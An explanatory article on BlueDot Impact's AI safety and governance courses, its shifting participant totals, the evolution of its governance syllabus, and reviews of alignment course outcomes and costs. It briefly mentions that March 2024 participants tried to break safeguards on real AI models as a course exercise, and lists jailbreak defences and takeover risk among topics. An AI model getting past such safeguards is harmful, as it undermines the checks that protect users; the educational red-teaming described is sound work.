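# BlueDot Impact's courses, its AI governance course and what became of participants

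## What courses does BlueDot Impact run, and how many people have taken them?

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems. AI governance means the laws, policies, standards and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. Biosecurity, as BlueDot teaches it, means preventing, detecting and responding to pandemics, including attacks that AI makes easier. According to its *About us* page, BlueDot began with reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. It moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026, and by late that year it had a team of 20, mostly in San Francisco and London.

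The Cambridge reading groups had trouble keeping newcomers, who lacked the background to follow the papers. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote a structured syllabus, and Cambridge Effective Altruism, a local group in a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, ran it as a seminar programme called AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.) The organisers tried the programme on a small group in early 2021 and opened the next round online to applicants anywhere. In August 2022 the team left to form BlueDot Impact so they could focus solely on courses, according to its founding announcement. The courses were later renamed AI Safety Fundamentals and kept that name until BlueDot moved them to its own site.

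### How a course works

People apply to join BlueDot's main courses, which it calls cohort-based, and take them in small groups that read the same material and meet on a schedule for live discussion. *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) describes how staff chose among applicants for one course. They scored each application on several metrics, then used the scores and their own judgement to grade it from "strong no" to "strong yes". They usually accepted applicants with the top two grades and some with neutral grades. Most decisions depended mainly on the answers to three open questions.

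Accepted applicants tell BlueDot when they are free, and BlueDot tries to match them with a group. According to the December 2026 page for BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, the usual starting course, each participant joins about eight peers. Each of the five units takes three hours of reading and writing, followed by a two-hour Zoom discussion led by a facilitator. Participants can take one unit a day for a week or one a week for five weeks. The course takes 25 hours in total and is free, and those who complete it get a certificate.

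The courses used to be much longer. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course*, from 2024, describes a twelve-week programme of around five hours a week, or roughly 60 hours in total. The first eight weeks were for reading and discussion in groups of about six, and the last four were for a project. Participants could pay what they liked at the end, and the course cost BlueDot about £600 per person. Someone who takes AGI Strategy today does less than half the work of someone who took the full governance course two years earlier, but a combined total counts them equally.

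Jones wrote that the number of places on BlueDot's courses had usually depended on how many facilitators the team could attract. In early 2024 BlueDot began hiring Teaching Fellows on short contracts, each to lead five to ten groups. BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*, posted in March 2024, announced this change and described new software that let people switch groups automatically. Staff had previously spent five to ten minutes on each request. The team could now launch a course every month instead of every four or five months.

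### The courses from 2021 to early 2025

The first course was on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A governance course followed before BlueDot existed. Its announcement, *AI Governance Course*, described an 11-week online programme of readings, discussions, talks and a project. The same team also ran a course on alternative proteins, which is not on BlueDot's current list.

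In October 2022, Ngo published a nine-week sequel to the alignment syllabus (*Alignment 201 curriculum*, Ngo 2022). It assumed that readers already knew the first syllabus, deep learning and reinforcement learning. Ngo meant people to read it on their own at first, and a discussion course was likely to follow a small pilot. BlueDot's 2026 course lists do not include it.

BlueDot Impact opened applications over the winter for the first alignment course under the BlueDot name, which ran from February to April 2023. That year the team redesigned the alignment course and wrote a new one on governance. In October it piloted a course on pandemics with 100 medical, public health and synthetic biology professionals.

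BlueDot Impact later added shorter courses. Its *5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* took three hours a day and had 20 places per course. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track* covered an adapted version of the governance curriculum in about 15 hours over five days. It had six rounds in January and February 2025, the last starting on 24 February. There was also an alignment fast-track. The shortest course, BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Operations Bootcamp*, consisted of six hours of online group discussion for people who specialise in operations. None of these courses still runs under its old name, but people can now take the main courses intensively, over five days for AGI Strategy and six for Technical AI Safety.

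### The 2025 redesign

BlueDot Impact rebuilt its courses in 2025, giving as its reason OpenAI's December 2024 announcement of o3, a model whose results in coding, mathematics and general reasoning surprised even specialists. The team concluded that progress would not slow down and that the existing courses were not comprehensive enough for what was coming.

The team interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety about how soon AI could pose major risks, how costly such systems would be to control, how fast their capabilities would spread to bad actors, whether AI would favour attack or defence, and how much evidence governments would need before acting. Experts who worried most about bad actors leaned towards central government control of AI training, while those who worried most about concentrated power leaned towards fully decentralised training, with society made more resilient to the consequences.

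BlueDot's response was to organise its teaching around defence in depth, an idea it took from nuclear reactors and aviation. A reactor has a containment vessel, backup cooling and fail-safes on its control rods, so that a fault in one does not cause a disaster. BlueDot sorted work on AI safety into five such layers:

| Layer | Purpose | BlueDot's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent | Stop rogue or hostile actors from building unacceptably dangerous systems | Controls on computing power, domestic regulation, treaties |
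| Detect | Find out what systems can do before they cause harm | Capability tests, research into models' internal workings, audits |
| Constrain | Keep dangerous systems under control | Alignment and control techniques, defences against jailbreaks |
| Withstand | Make society resilient to AI-enabled attacks | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, crisis response |
| Adapt | Get through the social changes that AGI would bring | Economic policy, new forms of governance |

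The argument for teaching all five was that nobody knows which will work, so the field needs people in each. This let BlueDot avoid choosing between the experts, which is a sensible hedge for a school, but the experts still disagree. A government cannot both centralise AI training and leave it decentralised, so a graduate who goes into policy will have to back one strategy, even if the course presented both.

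The plan had three levels. The first was a two-hour introduction open to everyone. The second was four parallel courses: AGI Strategy for leaders and entrepreneurs, AI Governance for policymakers, Technical AI Safety for machine-learning engineers, and Defensive Engineering for people who would build resilient infrastructure and response systems. The third was advanced programmes on particular problems, which specialists BlueDot had yet to hire would design. BlueDot planned to launch the four courses first, in late 2025, and the rest over the following year.

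The money for expansion came that same year, when Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, recommended $25,649,888 for BlueDot over three years, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy. The grant is for general support, so BlueDot did not have to tie it to a particular course or number of students.

### What is on offer in late 2026

Three of the four planned middle-level courses exist. BlueDot Impact's homepage listed AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety, Frontier AI Governance (frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose systems) and Biosecurity as open for applications in November 2026. Each course takes 25 to 40 hours.

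Defensive Engineering is not on the November homepage or in the fuller list that BlueDot Impact had online in July 2026. When BlueDot Impact told outside groups in 2026 which courses they could copy, it named the same four as the homepage. The fourth is biosecurity, which was not one of the four tracks in the 2025 plan. Part of Defensive Engineering's purpose, resilience against AI-enabled attack, falls within biosecurity, but the cybersecurity and infrastructure side has no course of its own.

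BlueDot partly covers the other two levels. The July list included The Future of AI, a two-hour, self-paced course, and by November the homepage listed a free 90-minute course for complete newcomers. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* recommended AI Foundations, a two-hour primer, for people with gaps in their technical background. The Technical AI Safety Project Sprint is the closest to an advanced programme. Participants spend 30 hours contributing to safety research or engineering and meet weekly with an expert mentor. Applicants need coding experience, and BlueDot advises them to take Technical AI Safety first.

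The five layers have changed too. A 2026 BlueDot Impact outline of AGI Strategy has no separate layer for detection. It goes from preventing dangerous training to constraining dangerous capabilities, and then to withstanding dangerous actions.

Besides running courses, BlueDot has awarded $12.6 million in grants for career changes and new projects. It also runs in-person programmes such as Context Week, a four-day experiment it wrote up in September 2026.

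### How many people

BlueDot has published a long series of totals, and two of those below are preserved on other sites. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact* has a copy of BlueDot's homepage from 20 March 2026, and Impactpool's *BlueDot Impact*, a profile on a jobs site, includes BlueDot's description of itself from about the same time.

| Date | Figure | BlueDot's term | Where it appeared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
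| 2022 | 342 | Offers of a place, alignment course only | BlueDot's own count |
| March 2024 | Over 2,000 | Graduated from AI safety courses since 2022 | BlueDot Impact, blog |
| January–February 2025 | 2,000+ | Course alumni | AI Safety Fundamentals, governance fast-track |
| 2025 | About 5,000 | Trained | BlueDot Impact, redesign post |
| March 2026 | 6,000+ | Alumni | Longterm Wiki, copy of homepage |
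| Spring 2026 | Over 7,000 | Trained | Impactpool, profile |
| July 2026 | Over 5,000 | Professionals trained | BlueDot Impact, course list |
| November 2026 | 10,000+ | Alumni | BlueDot Impact, homepage |
| December 2026 | 12,000 | Trained | BlueDot Impact, AGI Strategy page |

Some of the figures probably conflict because the text is outdated. The early 2025 figure of 2,000+ conflicts with the figure of 5,000 from the same year, but the sentence containing it also appears word for word on the 2024 governance page, so someone seems to have copied it without updating it. The July 2026 figure also looks outdated, because it appeared alongside a London headquarters and $35 million raised, when BlueDot's total by November was $71 million.

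The early numbers are harder to reconcile. BlueDot's timeline gives 400 participants for 2022 and 900 people trained in 2023, a total of 1,300. Yet by March 2024 BlueDot was reporting more than 2,000 graduates, and graduates should not outnumber the people who took the courses. The timeline's 3,500 for 2024 brings the total to 4,800, which agrees with the "about 5,000" figure from 2025.

Published figures differ even for individual rounds. An August 2022 job advert, *AGI Safety Fundamentals programme is contracting a low-code engineer*, gave the first three rounds as 15, 230 and 520 participants. But the organisers had accepted only 168 of about 260 applicants for the second round, in summer 2021. The figure of 520 is well above the 342 offers for the 2022 alignment course, perhaps because it includes the governance course that ran at the same time.

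If the March and December 2026 figures measure the same thing, BlueDot doubled its all-time total in under nine months. This is possible because it now starts courses every month and can take a group through one in a week. But its 2026 pages give only running totals, not the number of applications, acceptances or completions for each course, so outsiders can't check the increase.

It is unclear whether the figures measure the same thing, because BlueDot does not define "trained" or "alumni" beside them. The December page gives both 12,000 trained and 10,000+ alumni. The terms seem to be interchangeable, rather than separating people who started a course from those who finished, because BlueDot's *About us* page uses 10,000+ both for "people trained" and for people who "have taken" its cohort-based courses. BlueDot also does not explain how it counts someone who takes two courses. This could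 affect the totals a good deal, as it encourages people to start with AGI Strategy and then specialise.

The completion rate depends heavily on how finishing is defined. For the March 2024 alignment course, Jones gave an average drop-out rate of 17%, which leaves 83% who stayed. In a later review, BlueDot Impact reported that 71% of that course's participants attended session 8 and 36% submitted a project. In the next round, in June 2024, 67% attended session 8 and 50% submitted a project. Neither review gives the number of people on the course.

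Data on acceptance rates are also incomplete. In 2022, BlueDot made 342 offers from 450 applications, accepting about three in four applicants. For March 2024, Jones reported acceptance rates of 63% for applicants who had heard of the course through the forum LessWrong, 58% for those who had heard of it through the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and 14% for those who had seen LinkedIn advertisements. The courses were selective, at least for some audiences. Later sections return to this because people whom BlueDot picked for their plans to work on AI safety may have gone into the field anyway.

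### Groups that run the courses themselves

Many people study BlueDot's material without taking a BlueDot course. Anyone may use the curricula and discussion guides if they credit BlueDot and do not present their course as an official one. In March 2024 BlueDot estimated that more than 100 local groups worldwide were using them this way. In *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum*, an organiser named Dillan advertised two Zoom groups that would each meet daily in the week of 31 August 2026 and cover one unit of the course a day. A commenter on a forum post by Kambar said that AIS Collab, another course provider, was starting an introductory course that drew on BlueDot's policy curriculum.

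BlueDot asks these groups to email it the number of people who completed the course, but it has not stated whether it adds them to its totals. This could make a noticeable difference, since 100 groups of ten would be 1,000 people. Members of these groups do not go through BlueDot's application process, and only people in official groups get its certificates and career support. The totals therefore either leave out some people who completed the course or include some who never applied to BlueDot.

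## What does the AI governance course teach, and how has it changed?

BlueDot has taught four versions of its AI governance course since 2023. They differ so much that participants from 2023 and late 2026 may have had almost no readings in common. The older versions mainly surveyed policy proposals. Participants now spend more of their time judging evidence and defending a position.

| Version | Format | Subjects, in order |
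| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Eight weeks of study, then four of project work | Machine learning, catastrophic risks, why safety is hard, regulation, non-proliferation, international agreements, other proposals, careers |
| 2024–25 | Eight weeks of study, then four of project work | How AI works, its promise and dangers, foundations of governance, policy tools, current law, company policies, proposals, careers |
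| Early to mid 2026 | Six units, advertised in July as 25 hours | Evidence about AI, who has power over it, proposals, rapid progress, contested questions, careers |
| Autumn 2026 | Six units, about 40 hours | The same, with newer readings |

### The 2023 course

Participants in 2023 followed a single argument from week to week. According to BlueDot Impact's self-paced *AI Governance Course*, advances in machine learning could lead to catastrophe through AI systems in conflict with human interests, AI-assisted bioterrorism or worse wars. Standards and regulation could reduce the danger, for example through model testing and security measures. But some countries might not regulate, and the next two weeks covered ways to address that. A cautious group of countries could keep a lead in AI through export controls on hardware, information security and immigration policy, then use the lead to reduce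 the risks. The group could also bring in more countries through treaties, if there were ways to check compliance without exposing secrets.

A participant posted the full reading list as *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*. The week on regulation included *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. For non-proliferation, participants read Lennart Heim's introduction to compute governance, the use of control over AI chips to influence what people build with them. A week later they read Yonadav Shavit on how inspectors could monitor chips to enforce rules on training large models. BlueDot itself wrote seven of the readings for the first seven weeks, perhaps because the field had few introductions for beginners.

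In BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)*, ideas outside this argument came late. Slowing down AI and a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, were both covered in week seven, which had 58 minutes of reading, less than any of the six weeks before it.

The project phase had four tracks, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Foundational concepts to understand AI* (2023). One track, on building AI governance as a field, began with more reading, including a paper on lessons from public health for the organisers of a new field.

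Other teachers kept using this syllabus. In *AI Governance* (June 2024), Nie shared slides and activities based on it from a course at Sciences Po, a French university.

### The 2024–25 course

BlueDot had probably replaced the 2023 syllabus by then. In May 2024, BlueDot Impact (2024) published an audio version of a UNESCO text on AI ethics that was an optional reading in the next syllabus. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2024-2025)* lists that syllabus, which has no units on non-proliferation or international agreements. The change is easy to miss because BlueDot kept its old summary. BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course* (2025) is marked as last updated in April 2025 but describes the 2023 course, including its emphasis on foreign policy.

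The new course was broader and relied less on one argument. The core readings in *Unit 2*, on the promise and perils of AI, included Dario Amodei's optimistic essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and an article on why transformative AI is very hard to achieve. The 22 optional readings ranged from a techno-optimist manifesto to reports on wrongful arrests and on AI in the bombing of Gaza.

Participants then studied existing rules. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* had overviews of AI regulation around the world and an article on the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill. The veto came in September 2024, so BlueDot must have updated the reading list after launching it. In *Unit 6*, participants read about responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable.

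The course spent one week, *Unit 7*, on proposals for new rules. The eight core readings covered ideas as different as international institutions, control of computing power and faster development of defensive technology. BlueDot allowed two hours and ten minutes for the readings, an average of 16 minutes each, which is enough time to learn what a proposal is but not to evaluate it.

The course was meant for policymakers, policy researchers and people with technical backgrounds, although AI Safety Fundamentals expected at least a quarter of those accepted to fit none of these groups. In the project phase, participants worked on an idea of their choice and met weekly to give each other feedback. BlueDot wrote, without giving examples, that top projects had put people in touch with government policy teams or directly influenced government policy.

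By April 2025, BlueDot may have begun to separate the project from the course. The course's list of eight units has no project unit, and the last, *Unit 8*, includes an announcement of a separate AI Governance Project Sprint.

The governance fast-track, which ended in February 2025, had no project. Participants studied alone for two hours a day and joined a daily 90-minute discussion, for a total of 17.5 hours over five days, a little more than the 15 BlueDot advertised. AI Safety Fundamentals expected applicants to have taken its introductory course on transformative AI, or something equivalent, and to know roughly how a bill becomes law. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*, on company policies, had four core readings and took 80 minutes, compared with six readings and 150 minutes in the full course.

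### Frontier AI Governance in early 2026

By 20 March 2026, BlueDot was taking applications for the governance course from its 2025 redesign under the name Frontier AI Governance. On a page preserved in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Fundamentals Governance Track*, BlueDot argued that governments were making decisions about AI without enough people who understood it.

BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* course already had its present six-part structure when an early menu listed five debates for Unit 5, three of them marked as work in progress. Those three were about how much control governments should have over AGI, the prospects for international governance, and the geopolitics of AI capabilities that could also cause catastrophes. The autumn version offers only the other two, on open models and on slowing development. The course no longer has a unit on international agreements, as it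 did in 2023, but participants still read a draft treaty.

In autumn, BlueDot changed the readings more than the structure. Unit 2 began with the International AI Safety Report in March and now begins with an article about a 2026 security incident. Unit 3 now begins with *Radical Optionality*, a strategy paper by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock that the unit did not include in March. BlueDot also moved an essay by the scientist Michael Nielsen from the optional list to the core of Unit 4, and made the essay's companion piece optional.

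### The six units since autumn 2026

AI Safety Montréal's *Frontier AI Governance course* outlines all six units as BlueDot updated them in September 2026. AI Safety Montréal is an independent group that follows BlueDot's curriculum but meets in person for three hours a week.

Unit 1 covers how to read the evidence on AI systems. Participants study OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the company's own report on the model, and compare it with outside tests, including one from METR. METR is a nonprofit that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time a person would need to do it. In BlueDot Impact's *Independent Evaluations*, participants consider whether those tasks resemble the work or risks they care about, and whether any of the results should change a government's decision. For the exercise, they write a short briefing for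 a decision-maker.

BlueDot Impact's *Power, Windows, and Dependencies* comes next and covers who could act on such evidence. It starts from the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the assigned article, Arnold and Llerena conclude that it is unclear whether any law required anyone to report the incident. Participants also read METR's comparison of companies' safety policies and a paper by Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer on how China views AI risks. BlueDot wants participants to distinguish the legal authority to act from the staff, access and technical skill needed to do so, and expects most institutions to have one without the other. Participants then draw a map of the main actors.

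In Unit 3, participants compare whole strategies. A report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, sorts nine of them by whether governments or private actors would be in control and whether power would be centralised or distributed. It also rates each for feasibility and for the risks of AI takeover, war and concentrated power. Another reading in BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies the assumptions behind five American proposals. Participants then make the best case they can for a view they disagree with.

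Unit 4 stress-tests those strategies. The readings in BlueDot Impact's *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion* begin with a paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse on what might happen if AI greatly sped up research. Another reading, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that a state trying to dominate AI would provoke rivals to sabotage its efforts, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres. The course author adds that this already roughly describes the world. Such comments give the course a point of view, but the author presents them as opinions. In a note on an essay by Richard Ngo, the course author warns participants that the lesson for governance is the author's own, not Ngo's.

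### An exercise step by step

In BlueDot Impact's *Exercise* for Unit 4, for example, participants assume that AI progress has become self-reinforcing, that capabilities are therefore improving faster than institutions can keep up, and that states and companies are racing each other. They then take the governance approach they find most convincing and identify where it would fail first, and why.

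In an invented example, a participant chooses a law requiring AI companies to report dangerous capabilities to a government agency. Under the exercise's assumptions, the law might first fail because the agency takes a month to assess each report, and by then the company has a stronger model.

The participant now has to fix the proposal. BlueDot suggests features such as sunset clauses, triggers for stronger action and a wider distribution of power, and wants participants to specify the authority, information and capacity each change would need. In this example, the agency could place its own engineers inside the companies and gain the power to halt training when a test result crosses a threshold.

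An agency that can halt training could abuse that power or favour one company, so the participant has to decide who would oversee it and whether a more distributed arrangement could still act in time. They then use the CSET report and OpenAI's account of its own work to say how much they think AI would speed up research. They also say what they would change if progress were slower, faster or more uneven.

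The result is a one-page brief on how the proposal would have to change, and at what cost. Someone who doubts that AI progress will speed up this way has little room to dispute it, because the exercise assumes it until the step on research speed. They could still find the method useful, because a law can also fail when change is slow.

### Taking a position and making a plan

Each group picks one debate for Unit 5. BlueDot Impact's *How should we handle open weights as models get more capable?* covers models that anyone can download and run. BlueDot treats the question of whether to release open models at all as settled, because good ones are already widespread. Participants still have to decide about future releases, and one reading, by Ryan Greenblatt, is about when a release would become too dangerous.

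The alternative question is whether to slow frontier development. Participants read a statement by 1,386 AI company employees, Anthropic's policy on scaling up its models, OpenAI's account of how it paces its own work, and a draft treaty. BlueDot Impact's *When, if ever, should frontier development be slowed* also lists readings by opponents of slowing down, such as Nora Belrose, who argued in 2023 that a pause would backfire. In about a page, participants either defend continued development or say what they would restrict, who would decide, on what evidence, and what would let work restart. They must also answer the strongest objection from Belrose or the philosopher Nick Bostrom and explain where they are least sure.

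Unit 6 covers participants' own careers. In BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point*, they write down what they now believe, which uncertainties could change their minds, and three to five things that someone needs to do. Then they list their skills, contacts and constraints, including whether they can take a financial risk. Some prompts, such as how they would spend a $1 million grant tomorrow, are meant to stop them hedging. They finish by choosing one action for the next 30 days and writing a six-month plan, then ask their group to argue that the plan is wrong.

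### What changed and what did not

The course also had exercises in 2023, but more depends on them now that there is no project phase and participants carry their positions from one unit to the next. The reading has also grown, from at most two hours per unit in 2023 to between two and almost four hours in the current units on power, rapid progress and contested questions.

None of the core texts from 2023 are among the core readings that AI Safety Montréal lists for 2026. Allan Dafoe's overview of AI governance has moved from Unit 3 of BlueDot Impact's 2024–25 course to Unit 1, but some other core texts from that course have become optional.

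In July 2026, BlueDot's course list advertised the AI governance course as 25 hours long and recommended taking AGI Strategy first. By November, BlueDot advertised the course, *Frontier AI Governance*, as taking around 40 hours and required no earlier BlueDot course. BlueDot did not explain either change on the course page.

The workload may have grown less than these numbers suggest. The early 2026 menu already listed three hours and 40 minutes of reading for Unit 4, the same as now, plus an hour for the exercise. Six units of that length, each with a two-hour discussion, come to 40 hours. It seems likely that BlueDot partly corrected an estimate that was too low, although one unit is weak evidence for the whole course.

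BlueDot no longer recommends taking AGI Strategy first, which puts beginners at a disadvantage because the current course, unlike the 2023 and 2024–25 versions, does not open with a unit on how AI works. BlueDot now advises "some familiarity with AI capabilities and risks", but a lawyer with no technical training can join and start on a system card in the first week.

### Who the course is for

BlueDot now describes three kinds of participant: technical people exploring governance, people considering a career in AI governance, and professionals in fields such as law, diplomacy or journalism. This is broader than the 2024 description, which listed policymakers first. In both descriptions, BlueDot told people who wanted help using AI safely in a business to look elsewhere.

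BlueDot acknowledges that the course "draws heavily on US examples", alongside others from the UK, the EU, China and international bodies. Participants read Anton Leicht on when Congress might pass AI laws, and a CSET analysis of five proposals, all of them American. Other readings cover China and Britain, but none of the core readings in AI Safety Montréal's outline is about the EU's AI Act.

Someone who wants to work in Brussels therefore has to work out more of how the material applies there on their own. Earlier participants had more help. The 2023 careers week had separate guides to the United States, China and Europe, and the 2024–25 course had optional readings on the EU's AI Act and on AI in the Global South.

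### Criticism

Outside opinions of the course have been mostly favourable. Michael Aird of IAPS called the earlier syllabus probably the best public reading list on AI governance, though BlueDot chose that quote for its own course page. *Overview of introductory resources in AI Governance* (2024) recommended the course to people who had a policy or technical AI background and wanted depth, or who had already read something more introductory. That advice fits the 2026 course even better, which no longer has an introductory unit.

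A more serious criticism came from a BlueDot facilitator who thinks the courses are great. The facilitator wrote that participants struggle most with knowing what to do next, and that even very experienced people in diplomacy and defence can struggle with this. The facilitator was reluctant to send them to yet another course or fellowship, and often suggested they start publishing on Substack. The facilitator thinks the field spends a lot on training but offers few places to practise.

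Unit 6 partly addresses such complaints, whether or not BlueDot intended it to. Participants leave with a plan that others have criticised, and BlueDot points them to fellowships and its own grants. But writing a plan doesn't give them the practice they got in the old project phase, when they had four weeks to make something. The current course's one-page briefs are closer to what a busy official would read, but they are exercises, and participants have to find a real audience on their own.

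The facilitator was talking about BlueDot's courses in general and did not say how many participants had this difficulty. The remark appeared in a post about a policy-writing competition that the facilitator had launched to give such people something to do.

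## What do the detailed reviews of the alignment course show?

BlueDot's most detailed reviews are of its alignment course, and all date from 2024. One tracked how many people from the 2022 course went on to work on AI safety. The others covered two 2024 rounds and measured what participants did during the course.

### The 2022 participants two years later

BlueDot Impact published the follow-up in May 2024. The team had run that course at Cambridge Effective Altruism before founding BlueDot. They received 450 applications and made 342 offers.

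BlueDot Impact used application forms, which asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, experience in AI safety and career plans, to judge how many of the 342 were already working on AI safety. It counted 18. For the follow-up, the team searched each person's LinkedIn profile, personal website and blog for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and surveyed alumni in January 2024. They concluded that 123 people were now working on AI safety roughly full-time, 105 more than at the start.

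Of those 105, 20 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied. Some planned a different career and others had no plans. BlueDot compared what they wrote in 2022 with their later careers and survey answers, and concluded that most of the 20 would not be working on AI safety if they hadn't taken the course. The other 85 already had tentative plans to enter the field. BlueDot believes the course got them into useful roles sooner and made them more effective there.

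BlueDot's headline result was that the share working on AI safety rose from 5% to 37%. The second figure should be 36% (123 out of 342), but the error makes no practical difference.

### How much of the rise did the course cause?

BlueDot's own reasoning implies a much smaller effect than the headline. If 20 people would not have entered the field without the course, the other 103, or 30% of the 342, would have been there anyway. By that reasoning, the course raised the share in the field from 30% to 36% and helped the 85 get there sooner. The 30% may be a little high, because without the course some of the 85 might still have been looking for a job in early 2024.

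Even the figure of 20 is uncertain. BlueDot wrote "most of the 20" in the body of the post but counted all of them in the conclusion. Someone with no career plan who applies for a long course on AI alignment may already be moving towards the field. But applicants have a reason to exaggerate their interest, so the course may have influenced a few of the 85 more than their forms suggest. The survey answers might help, but BlueDot did not report how many people replied, and people can't easily know what they would have done without the course.

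For comparison, BlueDot could have searched online in the same way for the 108 applicants who didn't get offers. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) examined 17 training programmes, including BlueDot, and found that none had published such a comparison. Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants just above the cut-off for acceptance with those just below it, who are probably about equally able.

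There is some reason to think this would work for BlueDot. In the March 2024 round, Jones found that 14% of the applicants with the top grade submitted a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the other participants. The top-graded applicants were no more likely to attend regularly, although facilitators recommended them more often. If the grades are such a weak predictor of how people do on the course, then a rejected applicant with a borderline grade is a reasonable stand-in for an accepted one.

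Jones also looked up a few rejected applicants from that round. Some seemed to be seriously trying to get into AI safety, or had already succeeded. Jones checked too few people to estimate how common this was, but some did enter the field without taking the course.

The course's estimated effect depends heavily on how many participants would have worked on AI safety without it. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20% of comparable people who never took the course were working on AI safety two years later. Then about 68 of the 342 participants would have been expected to do so anyway, and the course would account for 55 of the 123 who did. If the rate were 10%, the course would account for 89.

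The field was also growing. BlueDot Impact wrote that graduates had far more opportunities in 2024 than in 2022. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the two measurements, and drew many people's attention to AI. Some of the 342 probably took jobs that did not exist when they applied to the course.

BlueDot's claim about the other 85 is harder to test, because it did not estimate how much time the course saved them. Other programmes have tried to estimate this. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research training programme, reported in a comment on Thomas-Walters's post that 10% of its alumni thought MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. These figures are participants' own guesses, but they give some indication of the time saved.

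Another difficulty is that the 342 are people who received offers, because BlueDot had no reliable attendance records in 2022. The 123 "graduates" may therefore include people who attended few sessions or none, and whose careers can hardly be credited to the course. Counting everyone is not necessarily a flaw, though. Medical trials often count everyone assigned to a treatment, because leaving out the dropouts can make the treatment look better than it is.

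Still, 123 is a large number for such a small field. In October 2026, BlueDot Impact published an interview that put the number of people working full-time on making AI go well at two to three thousand. The course reached many of the people who were about to enter the field, however much or little it did for them.

### What it cost

BlueDot put the cost of the 2022 course at roughly £440 per student. For 342 people, that comes to about £150,000.

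Dividing the cost by all 105 people gives about £1,430 for each additional person working on AI safety. This is right only if none of them would have entered the field without the course, and BlueDot does not claim that. Dividing by the 20 gives about £7,500, which counts all 20 as the course's doing but leaves out anything it did for the other 85. If "most of the 20" meant 15, the cost would be about £10,000 each. In the invented example with 55 people, it would be about £2,700.

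All of these figures also depend on £440 being the full cost and applying to everyone who received an offer. BlueDot did not itemise this cost. The work included three months of one person's time on logistics and two weeks of two people's time on applications. The total presumably excludes the participants' own time and the cost of any later fellowship or grant that helped them find work.

Even £10,000 is not much for the field. BlueDot Impact now offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into it. So a fairly small effect, if real, could have made the course good value.

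### Why the 2024 reviews measured something else

Jones (2024) explained in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that BlueDot wanted more people with the motivation, skills and knowledge to have a positive impact, but that this was very difficult to measure directly. Even with perfect information about graduates' work and BlueDot's part in it, the results would come slowly, because many people need further training first. BlueDot could not wait two years to find out whether each round had gone well, so it tracked attendance, ratings of the readings, participants' understanding, and the number and quality of their projects.

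| | February 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attended the last session before projects | About 44% | 71% or 74% | 67% |
| Submitted a project | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | Not published | 15% | 28% |

The two figures for March 2024 come from different reviews. The June review gave 71% attendance for "session 8" of the March course, but session 8 was the first project session, and Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, had reported 54% attendance for it. The 71% probably refers to session 7, the last before the projects, for which the earlier review gave 74%. Attendance fell slightly in June, when the course was a week longer, whether the March figure was 71% or 74%.

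Jones compared the March attendance with completion rates of 2–15% for typical eight-week online courses. This comparison favors BlueDot, since those courses usually take anyone who signs up, while BlueDot chose its participants and put them in small groups that expected them every week. Attendance at university tutorials, which Jones put at roughly 30–60%, is a closer comparison.

The 2023 figures are a weak baseline. The attendance figure is an estimate, and that round was the first to include projects. BlueDot Impact later called the project phase "totally unstructured and not helpful" and noted that the 2023 projects were more about career planning than research, so the rise from 17% to 36% compares two different assignments.

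The rise from March to June 2024 is more informative, because the two assignments were similar. BlueDot's standard for high quality was also fairly demanding. A project had to be new work, clearly communicated, directly relevant to AI safety and likely to be useful to others.

In June, BlueDot hired judges through a formal process for the first time. Before that, its own staff, contacts and some facilitators had done the judging. BlueDot also told participants more clearly what the judges would look for. Some of the improvement in quality may come from stricter attention to the scoring criteria, or from different people applying them.

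The participants may also have changed, since BlueDot revised its application form between the rounds. A different mix of participants could affect the results a lot. In March, Jones found that 27% of PhD students submitted a high-quality project, compared with 6% of postdocs and professors.

Projects are also an imperfect guide to who will contribute to AI safety. Jones called the measures "highly lossy proxies for impact" and gave examples of people they missed. One participant in national security did a promising project at work but couldn't share it. Others already had senior jobs in governments or think tanks and skipped the project to focus on their work. BlueDot would record these people as having submitted nothing, though they were arguably the ones it most wanted to reach.

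Participants could also graduate without a project. Jones (2024) reports in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that in March, BlueDot gave certificates to people who attended almost all of the learning sessions, or who attended most of them and submitted a project of at least moderate quality. A graduate could therefore have done original research or only attended seven discussions.

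### How the course changed

In 2022 the syllabus was a fixed list of readings, and each discussion plan was a few open-ended questions. BlueDot redesigned the course during 2023, adding exercises and structured activities. By March 2024, participants were role-playing scenarios about AGI, trying to break the safeguards on real AI models, and researching a topic to explain to another group member.

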